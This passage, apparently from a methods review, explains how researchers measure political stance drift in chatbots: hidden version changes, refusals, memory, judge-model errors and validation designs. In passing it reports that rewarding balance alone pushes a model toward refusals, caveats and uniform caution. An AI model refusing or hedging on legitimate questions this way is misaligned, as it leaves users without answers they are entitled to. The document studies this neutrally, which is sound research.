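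The chatbots scored each action from −5 to +5 for its long-term effect on Americans, so no judge had to interpret their text. Vasilyev also had them score 15 hypothetical reforms. He started a new temporary chat each time to keep earlier conversations from influencing the scores.

He then calculated the average absolute difference between scores given d days apart:

difference(d) = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|.

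The average difference between a chatbot's answers to the same question is not necessarily zero when the chatbot hasn't changed. A chatbot that answers +2 or +3 at random will differ from itself by 0.5 on average, whether the two answers are a minute or a month apart. Only an increase in this difference over time is evidence of drift.

For the presidential actions, two runs of the same model on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the actions, which he shuffled every day but kept the same for both of a day's runs. For Claude and Gemini, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap between runs increased from one day to 25.

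Shuffling a list therefore had about as much effect as the passing of several weeks. A researcher who compared only the same-day difference with the 25-day difference would have counted both effects as drift. The absolute difference, like the distance between embeddings, has no political direction. Finding one would require keeping the plus and minus signs and looking separately at actions by Democratic and Republican presidents.

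After 25 days, the scores from Claude and Gemini had changed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the same-day differences between chatbots from different companies. Most of the month's drift was small by this comparison, but there were important exceptions.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. The most visible sign was that "incognito mode" became "Temporary chat", but the scores also changed immediately and stayed different for the rest of the month.

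Claude Opus 5 changed for a shorter time, giving much more neutral scores on five of the seven days from September 15 to 21. Its scores returned to normal on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the study, and Vasilyev could not explain the episode.

| Chatbot | Days | Average distance of scores from zero | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
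|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Before September 27 | 3.20 | 4.05 |
| Mistral | From September 27 | 2.50 | 2.92 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | Five unusual days | 1.97 | 2.56 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | Other days before September 22 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | From September 22 | 2.86 | 3.06 |

Vasilyev chose the five unusual days after seeing the data, which makes any difference look more impressive. He therefore also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. Most of the differences remained statistically significant, even though four of the days before the release were ordinary.

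Changes like these could easily look ideological. The five chatbots' scores averaged +2.65 for Obama's actions and −2.95 for those of Trump's second term, a gap of 5.60 points. If a chatbot with those averages moved every score a fifth of the way toward zero, the gap would shrink to 4.48. A researcher who used the gap to measure partisanship would report a move toward Trump, even though the chatbot still rated the same actions good and the same actions bad.

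How often researchers test a model also matters. Weekly tests of Opus 5 on Thursdays would have missed the episode. Weekly tests on Tuesdays would have recorded an unusual score on September 15 and a normal one on September 22, which would look like a sudden and lasting change.

Vasilyev found a third change only by asking the Claude models each day when their knowledge ended. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer and it rated the reforms as less contested, while its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name. If so, a change of model can alter style without much effect on political judgments.

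Apps change often, and models accessed through an API can too. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. He ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, only one was still available under the same name a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths as large. Either the provider had replaced the model behind the name, or it had changed how it ran the same model. The test concerned investment, not politics, but a political study that relied on the name to identify the model would have had the same problem.

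*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

A hidden change can also affect how a model responds to the format of a question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied format effects using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Someone who answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?", but models often don't. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested without extended reasoning, strongly favored the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no preference for either word, but it tended to endorse whatever action the question proposed.

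If a provider replaced one such model with another, answers to a yes-or-no political questionnaire could shift even if both models held the same stances. Huang therefore treats the test date, model version and request settings as part of what a test measures. He also had models state their decisions in free text and used a second model as a judge to record which side they had taken. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the cases both scored, so this method avoids the yes-or-no format without adding much disagreement over scoring.

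### When the average stays the same

Grok's position varied widely across the one-time comparisons, but those studies used different methods. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 in an experiment on six companies' systems. Scripted users revealed their politics during a conversation, then asked questions such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

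Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first decided whether each reply took a position. They then scored the replies that did from 0 to 10, where 10 was the most liberal answer on abortion. Timoneda counted a reply that described both sides without choosing one as a refusal, not as a moderate answer. The judges agreed with each other in 93.9 percent of cases, and their results correlated at 0.74 with a human coder's on a sample of 700.

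Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3. Grok 4.3 still adapted its answers on abortion to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. Yet Grok's average position barely changed.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives ask about abortion. The old version gives 15 of the liberals a liberal answer that scores 8, gives 15 of the conservatives a conservative answer that scores 2, and refuses everyone else. If refusals count as 5, the average is 5. The new version refuses all the liberals but treats the conservatives as before. The average falls only to 4.78, but every position the chatbot now takes is conservative.

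The average of the answers that take a position falls from 5 to 2. This overstates the change in another way, because the chatbot still gives conservatives the same answer. A drift study therefore needs to report how often a model takes a position as well as which position it takes. This requires many conversations. In the main experiment, Grok refused to take a position in 85 percent of its replies about abortion, so only 122 replies took one.

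Comparing only two versions can also miss changes in between. Phan and colleagues ran their test of even treatment on several releases of Grok. A higher score means that left-wing and right-wing subjects are treated more alike in the model's wording.

| Version | Even treatment |
|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 30.4% |
| Grok 4 | 26.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% |

Grok 4.3 scored 5.2 points lower than Grok 3, but the change between them wasn't steady, because Grok 4.1 Fast scored far higher than either. OpenAI's scores also rose and fell, with 42.6 percent for GPT-5, 31.9 percent for GPT-5.1 and 38.0 percent for GPT-5.5. These scores don't show whether a model moved left or right, but they do show that comparing only two releases can miss large changes between them.

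Nobody can repeat Timoneda's test on Grok 3 because, like many older models, it is no longer available. In Facchini's study, providers had retired two of the four original models within a year and had withdrawn a third model from the service he used to access it. The successors he tested still favored founders from elite universities, but to a different degree.

If a researcher in a long study replaces each retired model with its successor and plots the results as one continuous line, a difference between two models will look like drift in one. The line can still describe what a company's users received, but the researcher should mark each replacement. Testing the old and new models while both are available would show how much of the change comes from the replacement. The time for this may be short, since Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice, and missed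 the promised period in both cases he could check.

### News and search results

A chatbot's answers can also change because the world has changed. If inflation falls, a model with web search should give a different answer about the economy, even if its political leaning has not changed.

Cen and colleagues designed their study to separate these effects. Some of their questions had answers that the campaign shouldn't affect, such as how people debated healthcare before 2024. Others concerned current events, such as which candidate voters trusted more on the economy. They put both kinds of question to three models, with and without web search.

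In principle, news should affect a model's answers only if the model has search and the question is about current events. If the answers of a model without search change, the cause must be the model, the service or the researchers' own software. Search results can also change without any news, for example if the search engine ranks them differently, so answers about older events are a useful check on the search tool.

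Around September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about current events changed even though it had no access to search, while its other answers showed no clear abrupt change. One day it wrote that a prediction about Harris reflected a "net unfavorable rating", and the next day it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". Without results from the version that lacked search, a researcher could easily have attributed such a change to the campaign.

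Cen and colleagues cut off every answer after 128 tokens, which caused another problem because models with search often used up the limit by restating the question. In mid-October, the results for GPT-4o with search shifted abruptly on both kinds of question. More of its answers had become incomplete at about the same time, which may explain the shift.

News can also affect how often a model answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals. The study used questions based on more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages about 421 topics and found that refusals varied across models and over time.

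*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports two examples from the system's weekly tests. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1 may have begun to refuse many more prompts about Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to its usual rate within a week.

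Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove the news caused these changes, though companies may have adjusted their policies in response to events. With 421 topics, coincidences are likely. If each topic had a 1 percent chance of a random jump in any week, an average of about four would jump each week, and some would probably be in the news.

Refusals can also distort a measure of stance. Suppose a model's average score is −0.5 on 20 questions about abortion and −0.1 on 180 other questions, for an overall average of −0.14. If it stops answering the abortion questions, its average becomes −0.10 and it seems to have moved right, although its other answers haven't changed. Comparing only the questions it answered both times avoids this error but ignores the refusals, so researchers should report refusals separately.

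### What the chatbot remembers about its user

Most of these studies used an API or temporary chats, which keep a user's history from affecting the answers, but real users often have memory turned on. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test of memory's effect on the answers.

Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections, the Princeton project's researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states. A browser extension submitted each political question to ChatGPT four times through each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans), with no information about which answers had used memory.

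The researchers asked twice with memory and twice without, so they could subtract random variation. Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. These results are preliminary.

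The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The average effect was small, but individual answers could change much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on.

A change in a study's mix of users can look like drift in the model. Suppose half of the users are Democrats and half are Republicans in the first month, and ChatGPT's memory shifts the answers Democrats get 0.10 standard deviations to the left and the answers Republicans get 0.10 to the right, so the average stays the same. If 70 percent of the users are Democrats the next month, the average moves left by 0.04 standard deviations, even though ChatGPT treats each user exactly as before.

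Keeping the same users avoids this, but the chatbot's memory of each user grows during the study. An account that contained little about politics in January may contain months of political conversation by June, and the study's own questions can become part of that memory. The Princeton design can help separate the effect of memory from other changes. If answers change with memory on but not with memory off, the chatbot is probably responding to what it has stored about the user. If answers change by the same amount in both conditions, the cause is more likely to be the model, the app or the news.

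## Experiments in which the change in stance is known

In an experiment, a researcher can change a model's stance on purpose, for example by rewriting the system prompt or training the model on one-sided text, and then check whether a measure detects the change. Studies of deployed chatbots can't show how accurate their measures are, because nobody outside the company knows how far a chatbot's stance moved.

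Such experiments can test a measure's sensitivity, the share of real stance changes it detects, and its specificity, the share of cases without a stance change in which it finds none. Sensitivity means little by itself, since a measure that always reports drift never misses any. Specificity is harder to achieve, and the cases used to test it have to include changes of topic and style. New versions of chatbots nearly always write a little differently, so a measure that reacts to style would find drift at almost every update.

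### Comparing answers before and after a new system prompt

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, simulated a company that rewrites its chatbot's system prompt to push an ideology. They borrowed a test that Levin and colleagues had designed for a different problem, finding out whether someone is using a company's system prompt without permission. The test needs only the chatbot's answers, so outsiders can run it. It has five steps:

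1. Put each of five questions to the chatbot several times under the old system prompt and equally often under the new one.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding, average the embeddings for each prompt, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
3. For each question, mix the old and new answers together, divide them at random into two sets of the original size, and calculate the similarity again.
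4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one or lower.
5. If the p-value is below 0.05, conclude that the system prompts differ.

If the prompt had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" would be meaningless, and the similarity computed with the real labels would look like those computed with shuffled labels. Shuffling within each question keeps differences between questions from affecting the result.

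Kröger and Barkett ran three experiments. In the first, they added one of 20 religious worldviews, ranging from evangelical Christianity to atheism, to a short neutral prompt. In the second, they added sympathy for one of 20 controversies or conspiracy theories and told the model to let that sympathy influence its answers without mentioning it. In the third, they rewrote the real system prompt of Grok 4 to favor a conservative Christian worldview. Each experiment included controls in which the two prompts being compared were identical.

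| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

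Overall, the test detected 98 percent of the changes and gave false alarms in 2.6 percent of the controls. The Grok result is weaker evidence than it appears because all 37 comparisons used the same rewritten prompt.

### A change in the text, but not its direction

A move to the left, an equal move to the right and a change of style alone can all lower cosine similarity by the same amount, so it cannot show whether a model has moved left or right. The embedding distances that Cen and colleagues tracked during the 2024 election have the same limitation.

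The experiments have the same limitation. Detecting either a prompt that made the model an atheist or one that made it an evangelical Christian would count as a success. Some of the conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, have no obvious place on a left–right scale.

The low rate of false alarms shows that random variation seldom triggers a detection, but a change in style still might, because no control changed the style alone. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the method may flag differences with no political meaning, and note that Levin and colleagues could detect even typing errors in a system prompt. Kröger and Barkett's own example of a biased prompt changes the format of the answer as well as its stance, and the format alone might be enough for a detection. Under the neutral prompt, the model answers a question about abortion with headings and bullet points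 that cover both sides. Under the biased one, it writes three paragraphs of prose against abortion.

Poor specificity would make most alarms misleading. Suppose a company makes 100 updates, of which 10 change stance, 60 change only style and 30 change nothing noticeable. If the test detects all 10 stance changes and 90 percent of the style changes, and raises one alarm among the other 30, it raises 65 alarms in total, and only about 15 percent of them involve a change in stance. The 90 percent is invented, because nobody has measured the real figure.

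Repeated testing adds more false alarms. With a threshold of 0.05, weekly tests of an unchanged chatbot would have about a 93 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests were independent. The method is still useful for deciding when to look more closely. Kröger and Barkett suggest following it with a comparison between the chatbot's answers and the positions of political parties.

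### Stance through the stages of training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured stance directly while training models. Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

The researchers used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They compared fine-tuning on WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and on Alpaca, which contains examples generated by a language model. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration.

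Each copy answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93 percent of 25,000 cases.

They calculated two quantities for each stance:

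drift magnitude = probability after training − probability before training

drift time = steps needed to come close to the highest or lowest probability / total steps.

Most of the change came early in fine-tuning. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and it came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 0.15. These results match the training data, as GPT-4o rated 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples as supportive.

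Alpaca's examples were supportive across topics, so a model that became more supportive after training on them may have learned to agree rather than moved to the left. In the United States, supporting immigration is a liberal position, but supporting the death penalty, another of the topics, is a conservative one.

The researchers then tried three preference optimization methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table shows how much the probability of support changed when they used UltraFeedback, a popular collection of answer pairs.

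| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for some of them, but a rise of 0.27 is not small compared with the 0.38 from fine-tuning. DPO also raised opposition to both immigration and climate action by 0.10.

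The two answers in each UltraFeedback pair mostly differ in length, tone or writing style, and rarely in stance. Training on them is therefore fairly close to changing a model's style alone, and a measure that responds only to stance might be expected to show little drift. The larger shifts could mean that the training changed the models' stances anyway, or that GPT-4o's ratings responded to the new style. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the checks on GPT-4o tested its overall accuracy, not whether its errors depend on style.

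### When the intended change does not happen

In their last experiment, Bhatia and colleagues tried to control how a model's stance changed. For 9,453 prompts, they had another model write one answer in favor of a position and one against it, and marked either the supportive or the opposing answers as better. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the smaller Llama model's support for immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO. It did not change with PPO, probably because PPO penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point.

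Researchers need to confirm that a model's stance changed before using the model to test a measure. Those who assumed that PPO had moved the model would have expected a good measure to find drift, and would have counted a correct result of zero as a failure.

The same is true when researchers tell a model which side to take. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had nine models write arguments on 112 debate propositions, each taking one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A second copy of the same model then read each argument and tried to identify the stance. No model recovered the original stance more than 70 percent of the time under the standard prompts. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

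| Instructed stance | Stance correctly recovered |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

The model classified about 82 percent of the moderate arguments as strong arguments on the same side. It would therefore usually miss the change if a chatbot softened its position from "agree strongly" to "agree." Experiments that make a neutral AI model strongly partisan don't reveal this weakness.

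To find out whether errors came from GPT-5.4's writing or its reading, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of its arguments about whether to abandon the use of AI. When told to agree with abandoning it, the model wrote 20 arguments that most of the people classified as disagreeing, so the error was in the writing. When told to disagree, it wrote arguments that people read as moderate but GPT-5.4 read as strong, so the error was in the reading. The human check covered only this one proposition, and GPT-5.4's treatment of arguments about abandoning AI may not be typical.

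Successfully changing a model's stance can also change its style. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) examines activation steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal numbers while it writes. Steering could make answers less formal, more repetitive or heavier in terminology. In one example, a model switched from "no" to "yes" and from a formal explanation to a joke. A word-count method might detect the change in style and appear to have detected the change in stance.

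### Separating refusal from political lean

A model that stops answering can also seem to have changed its politics. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* addresses this with item response theory, statistical methods that testing organizations use to estimate ability from exam answers. The researchers trained liberal and conservative versions of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They asked these four models and the two originals how much they agreed with 105 political statements, and collected 105 answers per statement from each model. A separate model sorted each answer into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

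The analysis has two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to avoid statement i:

P(avoid) = exp[α(i) × (θ − β(i))] / (1 + exp[α(i) × (θ − β(i))]).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid taking a side. β(i) is the value of θ at which a model avoids statement i half the time, and α(i) is how sharply the statement separates models that avoid it from models that answer it. If α(i) is 1 and θ is 2 above β(i), the model avoids the statement 88 percent of the time.

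The second stage leaves out the avoided statements and estimates a separate left–right position from the levels of agreement. It gives each statement its own weight and political direction, so it can partly adjust for differences in which statements the models answer. This adjustment would be less reliable if a model avoided the statements it would have agreed or disagreed with most strongly.

| Model | Original version | Liberal version | Conservative version |
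|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% avoided | 0.4% avoided | 1.7% avoided |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% avoided | 3.5% avoided | 12.6% avoided |

The second stage placed the liberal and conservative versions on opposite sides, so it responded to the intended change. But the researchers had used the same models to build the scale, which makes this a weak test. The trained versions also had system prompts that told them to express liberal or conservative values, so the results don't isolate the effect of training.

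The study concludes that ordinary models are less biased than earlier research suggested. The original GPT-3.5 took a side on only about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run. A chatbot that rarely takes a side will rarely show its users a political position, but so few answers are little evidence about its political lean.

At these rates, scoring refusals as 0 can cause a large error. Suppose both the original GPT-3.5 and its liberal version average −0.8 when they take a side, on a scale from −1 to +1. With refusals included, the liberal version averages −0.80 overall and the original −0.06. A company that replaced the liberal version with the original would seem to have moved its chatbot almost to the center, although the answers that take a side would be just as liberal as before.

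This may have happened in *Value Drifts*, where the neutral category includes answers that avoid taking a stance. Bhatia and colleagues note that WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, the model that avoided 93 percent of the political statements here. The large rise in neutral answers after training on WildChat could therefore mean that the models learned to avoid questions rather than to take more moderate positions.

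Hedging is harder to separate from moderation because a hedged answer can still take a side. A judge might score "The government should probably raise the minimum wage, although economists disagree about the effects" closer to the center than the same recommendation without the caveat. Liu and colleagues' reading of their arguments suggests that models may even misclassify cautious support as opposition. The two-stage analysis separates answers that take a side from answers that don't, but it can still mismeasure how strongly a hedged answer agrees.

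Training can make a model hedge more without anyone intending it. Phan and colleagues rewarded their model for both balance and helpfulness, and report that rewarding balance alone pushes a model toward refusals, caveats and uniform caution. Researchers measuring drift could easily mistake that caution for a change in political stance.

### The missing tests of word-count methods

No published experiment appears to have tested Wordscores, Wordfish or partisan phrase counts on chatbot answers whose topic or style changes while their stance stays fixed. Rozado's left- and right-wing models provide some evidence that phrase counts detect a change in stance, although the counts responded much more strongly to the left-wing model. They provide no evidence that the counts stay stable when only topic or style changes.

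There is good reason to expect errors from methods based on shared words. Besides missing reversals of stance, they can give very different scores to texts that take the same position in different words. One example in *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (2019) pairs a sentence against "homophobic outbursts" with one against "anti-gay propaganda". The paper proposes a method that also uses similarity of meaning, which should help with synonyms. It may help less with opposites such as "fewer" and "more", because words used in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings.

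*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), a study of judged answers, comes closer to the missing test. Chalkidis kept the chatbots the same and changed how he built the prompts. He generated 2,700 prompts from fixed templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" and another 2,700 with a language model that imitated real users. Both sets covered the same six topics, three kinds of task and three user stances. The estimated stances differed systematically between the sets, most visibly when the user was neutral. The templated prompts exaggerated the chatbots' lean in the direction of the text inserted into the template. But the prompts may have changed the stances the chatbots expressed, so the results don't show how the scoring responds to style alone.

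Some suitable material for a style test may already exist. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had a language model rewrite news headlines and descriptions in less emotional language and a conservative communication style, while keeping the facts and core viewpoints. The study tested readers' reactions but did not score the texts with scaling methods. The rewrites also show how hard it is to change style alone. In one example, an accusation became a view attributed to others and a definite effect became something that "could" happen, which some readers would call a weaker stance.

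*Computational Measurement of Political Positions* (2025), a review of methods that estimate positions from text, also calls for systematic benchmarking. For word counts on chatbot answers, at least four experiments are missing:

- **The same stance and reasons in a different style.** This would show how often longer answers, hedging or new stock phrases produce false drift.
- **The same stance with reasons from a different topic.** A model might keep supporting a higher minimum wage but argue from public budgets instead of rent.
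- **Opposite stances with the same topic and style.** A method that misses this change is measuring something other than stance.
- **Stance changes of several known sizes.** Real updates may be much smaller than the difference between a liberal and a conservative model, and a method that detects the large difference could miss the small one.

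## How to design and validate a drift measurement

Until somebody runs those experiments, researchers who measure drift have to build similar checks into their own studies. They also have to collect and save a model's answers while it is available, because they can't query it after its provider withdraws it. They can score the saved answers again later with a better method.

### Deciding what to measure

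The researcher should replace a vague question like "Has the chatbot moved left?" with one precise enough to measure, such as "How much did the average stance change between the May and November versions, across 100 equally weighted questions about US policy?" They should also decide in advance whether to study the app or the model behind it, and how to count refusals.

The scale needs a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to apply it. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, show that a label alone isn't enough, because one dataset of protests includes rallies in support of a person or an issue while another excludes them. "Left-wing" is at least as ambiguous as "protest". They recommend giving each category a short definition, notes on what it includes and excludes, and examples that do and don't fit. In a codebook for the minimum wage, an answer might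 count as supporting an increase if it recommends one, even with caveats, but not if it only lists arguments in favor.

A judge model may not follow the codebook. In one test, Halterman and Keith added a rule that a category does not apply to any document that mentions an elephant, then inserted a mention of an elephant into some documents. The two models they tested, small ones from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, did poorly. The models also made more errors when the categories had uninformative names such as "LABEL_1", or when the names were swapped between definitions, so they were relying partly on the names. Current judges should do much better, but the tests are easy to repeat. For example, a researcher can swap the names "supports" and "opposes" and check that the judge's labels swap too.

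### Separating the topic mix from stance

The topic mix stays fixed if a study asks the same questions each time and weights them equally. In a study of real conversations, the mix can change, and the researcher then needs to split the change in the average score into two parts.

Let w be a topic's share of the answers and s its average score at the first measurement, and let w′ and s′ be the same quantities at the second. The overall average changes by

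Σ w′ × s′ − Σ w × s.

Subtracting and adding Σ w′ × s leaves the total the same and gives

change = Σ (w′ − w) × s + Σ w′ × (s′ − s).

The first sum is the composition effect, the change that would have occurred if only the topic mix had changed. The second is the change in stance within topics. Here is an example with two topics, where positive scores are further right.

| Topic | Share before | Share after | Score before | Score after |
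|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Wages | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The chatbot moved left by 0.1 on both topics, but its average rose from 0 to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = +0.06, which looks like a move to the right. The average rose because the composition effect, 0.2 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.4) = +0.16, outweighs the within-topic change, 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.10.

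The formula could also use the old shares for the within-topic change and the new scores for the composition effect. The results are the same here because both topics' scores changed by the same amount. If immigration had fallen to +0.2 and wages had stayed at −0.4, the within-topic change would be −0.14 with the new shares and −0.10 with the old ones. Researchers can report both figures or their average.

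Composition effects can also occur within a broad topic. If users stop asking about visas for engineers and start asking about border security, the average score for immigration may change even if the chatbot's answer to each question stays the same. The safest approach is to treat every question as its own topic. A researcher with access to real conversations can put the same random sample of users' questions to both versions of the chatbot, which keeps the topics realistic and the mix fixed.

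### Collecting the answers

The archive should contain the exact text of every prompt and answer, the time of each request, the model's dated identifier, the system prompt if it is known, and all settings. Aksoy and colleagues published their code, prompts and outputs, which lets others rescore the answers. Since providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, researchers should spread the requests over several days. If both model versions are available, researchers can alternate requests between them so that the same news and the same faults in their software affect both.

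The archive should also include failed requests. When a chatbot refused to score the presidential actions or broke the required format, Vasilyev repeated the request in a new chat. This gave him a complete set of scores, but a drift study that repeats requests without recording the failures could miss a change in how often the chatbot refuses.

The order of the questions matters too. Because Vasilyev changed it only between days, he could not fully separate its effect from any change over time. Asking the questions twice a day, once in a fixed order and once in a new one, would separate the two. Asking each question in its own conversation would avoid the problem.

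### Scoring both versions with one frozen instrument

The researcher should then mix the old and new answers, hide which model version produced each one, and score them all with the same instrument. For a judge model, this means using the same model, prompt and scale. For a word-count method, it means using the same reference texts, word list and rules for preparing the text, and a rescaling that does not depend on which other answers are in the set.

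This is harder in a study that runs for years, because the provider may change or retire the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of texts with human labels, called anchors, and rescoring some of them with the current judge at regular intervals. A change in the chatbot can't affect these scores because the anchor texts never change. If the scores move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

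The method also has to allow for repeated checking. In Li's experiments, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score produced false alarms in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a calculation that resembles a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each new anchor score multiplies the wealth by

e = 1 + λ × (original gap − current gap),

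where the gap is the rescaled difference between the judge's score and the human label, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier scores. If the judge hasn't changed, e averages 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent, however often the researcher checks. Li bets in both directions, so a study with one score per text would need a threshold of 40.

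A similar calculation monitors the system being judged. If both alarms go off close together, Li attributes the change to the judge, because its scores can no longer support a conclusion about the system. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When the judge received stricter instructions instead, the method's explanation was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

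These experiments involved the quality of answers, not their politics. Anchors can also miss a change in the judge that affects only other kinds of text. If an updated judge scores hedged answers differently but all the anchors are blunt, the anchors' scores may stay the same. The anchor set should therefore include the styles that the chatbot uses.

### When errors differ between versions

Even a frozen judge can produce false drift if it makes different errors on the two versions' answers. High accuracy in an earlier test does not rule this out, because the new version's answers may differ from the texts in that test. Zaghouani, citing Grimmer and Stewart (2013) and Denny and Spirling (2018), notes that accuracy on held-out texts is not enough to support a substantive conclusion, particularly when the texts being studied differ from the test texts.

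Suppose a classifier labels each answer as left-leaning or not. Its sensitivity is the share of left-leaning answers that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it labels correctly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the share it will report, on average:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

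Suppose 30 percent of each version's answers are left-leaning, but the new version hedges more, so the classifier misses more of its left-leaning answers.

| Version | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.27 + 0.07 = 34% |
| New | 30% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.21 + 0.035 = 24.5% |

The classifier reports a fall of 9.5 percentage points when nothing has changed. Collecting more answers only makes this false result look more certain.

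If the error rates are known, solving the equation for the true share removes the error:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This gives (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.30 for the old version and (0.245 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.30 for the new one. But each version needs its own error rates. If a researcher applied the old version's rates to both, the estimate for the new version would be (0.245 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.18, and the false drop would grow from 9.5 points to about 12.

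Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third model judged whether they were right. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the 95 percent interval then ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

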